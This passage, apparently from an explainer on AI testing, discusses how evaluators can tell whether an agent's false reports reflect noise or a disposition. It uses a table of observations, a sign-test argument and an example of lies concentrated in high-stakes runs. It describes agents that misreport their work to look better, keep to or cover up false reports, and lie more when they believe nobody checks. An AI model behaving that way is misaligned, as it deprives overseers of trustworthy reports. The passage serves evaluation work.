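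A low rate by itself doesn't favor either explanation, since a strong disposition with a rare trigger also produces few lies. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If lies are noise | If they reflect a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of false statements | Some make the agent's work look worse | Nearly all make it look better |
| Higher stakes for the agent | Little change in the rate | The rate rises |
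| Agent believes nobody can check | Little change | The rate changes |
| Agent rereads its own false report | It often corrects it | It keeps to the story or covers it up |
| Repeats of one scenario | Lies scattered across scenarios | Lies cluster in certain scenarios |

The first row is easy to test because the tester only has to sort the false statements already found by whether they favor the agent. If false statements were equally likely to favor the agent or count against it, ten out of ten would favor it only 0.1% of the time. But a judge that looks only for boasts will miss the errors that count against the agent, so the tester has to check for all false statements.

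None of these observations is decisive alone. Ordinary mistakes also become more common on difficult tasks and can cluster where instructions are unclear. A model may write excuses under pressure because people do so in its training text, not because it has a lasting goal. For a release decision, this tendency still counts as a disposition, because the lies will recur under the same pressure. Chance and disposition can also act together. Circumstances may raise the probability of a lie to 20%, and chance then determines which runs contain one.

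The same rate of lying can do more harm if the lies are concentrated in high-stakes runs. Suppose an agent does 100,000 runs a day, of which 1,000 involve high stakes, and lies in 100 of them. If it lies at random, about one lie a day falls on a high-stakes run. If it lies only when the stakes are high, all 100 do, and it lies in one of every ten high-stakes runs. A test that samples runs in their usual proportions would measure a rate of 0.1% for both agents. To distinguish them, a tester has to run enough high-stakes scenarios to report their rate separately.
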